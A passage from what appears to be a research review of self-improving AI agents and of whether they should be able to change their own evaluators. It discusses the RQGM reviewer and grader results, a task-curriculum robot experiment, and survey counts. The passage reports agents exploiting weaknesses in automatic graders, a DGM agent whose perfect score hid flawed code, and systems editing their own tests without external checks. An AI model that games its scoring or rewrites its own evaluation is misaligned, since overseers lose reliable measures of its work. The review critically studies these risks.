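RQGM still leads when its own reviewer is excluded, but the reviewers disagree so much that their average is hard to interpret. One accepted 5% of the best RQGM writer's papers and another accepted 86%. All four reviewers use language models, and no human reviewer saw the papers. The agents clearly became better at satisfying automatic reviewers and may also have written better papers, but nobody can estimate λ without human judgments for comparison.

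RQGM also tries to correct its reviewers' bias toward AI-written papers. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. When RQGM replaces a reviewer, it rewards new reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29–31% of papers by RQGM's writers, and it agreed with the conferences' decisions 80% of the time.

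Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no person had graded the AI-written ones. The conferences had accepted half of the human papers, so the new reviewer was also too harsh on human work. This part of RQGM goes beyond its human labels, because the researchers chose to reward rejecting AI-written papers without evidence that each one deserved it.

The proof results show how much the choice of graders can matter. Three graders marked each proof out of 7, and one of them again came from RQGM.

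| Proof-writing agent | Average, three graders | Average, without RQGM's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.73 | 3.60 |
| Hand-built agent | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Best found by RQGM | 4.33 | 4.03 |

RQGM's lead over the hand-built agent disappears without its own grader. The averages imply that this grader gave RQGM's proofs about 4.9 points and the hand-built agent's just over 4. The grader might have been right, since on the labelled solutions it agreed with human experts more often than the other graders did. But the search had looked for proofs that graders of this kind would accept, so it may have found the graders' weaknesses. Human grades for the new proofs would help distinguish these explanations. The standard errors are about 0.4 points, so even the lead over the baseline is uncertain.

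### Changing the tasks

A system can also change its tasks while people keep control of the scoring. The DGM paper suggests evolving the tasks along with the agent, so that self-improvement is not tied to a single objective. Harder tasks could help once an agent solves nearly everything in a fixed set.

Iacob and colleagues tested a simple version on the robot task from *Hyperagents*. The search began with ordinary walking and then put a progressively larger obstacle in the robot's path, but jumping was still the final test.

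| Search | Average final score | Runs in which the robot jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 0.306 | 3 of 5 |
| Walking, then growing obstacles | 0.365 | 5 of 5 |

The result is promising, but a difference of two runs could easily be chance. People also chose the obstacles and their order. A robot may need to leap over a large obstacle, so these choices may have brought the search closer to the jumping test. The experiment supports changing the tasks during a search, but it does not show that an agent could choose useful tasks for itself.

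### Should the evaluation stay fixed?

Systems still rarely change their own evaluation. In 14 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guidelines or tests. Eight of those 14 studies reported no fixed external reference for the changes, so readers cannot tell whether a rising score came from a better agent or an easier evaluation. These counts are approximate because an AI assistant classified the studies and people checked only some of its classifications.

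The case for letting the system change its own evaluation is strongest where fixed tests have stopped being useful or never existed. Fixed tasks may be one reason hyperagents levelled off. On DeepSWE, the baseline stopped finding better agents while RQGM continued to improve. RQGM could also search for better paper-writing agents, which a benchmark with fixed answers would not allow.

The argument for keeping the evaluation fixed is that mistakes in it are hard to detect from inside the loop. A DGM agent with a perfect score looked like a success until people read its code, and RQGM's proof-writing agent looked better than the hand-built one until its own grader was removed from the panel. For coding, where tests can check the result, there is little reason to let the system control the final score, though it can still add its own reviewers or generate harder practice tasks during the search.

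For papers and other work without clear answers, checking each new evaluator against human labels, as RQGM does, seems much safer than letting the system accept any evaluator it writes. But Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may limit how good an evaluator can become. Repeatedly selecting evaluators on the same labelled examples can also favour ones that fit those examples by chance. People can add new labels, including for the agents' recent work, but this becomes harder if the agents' work is too difficult for experts to judge reliably.
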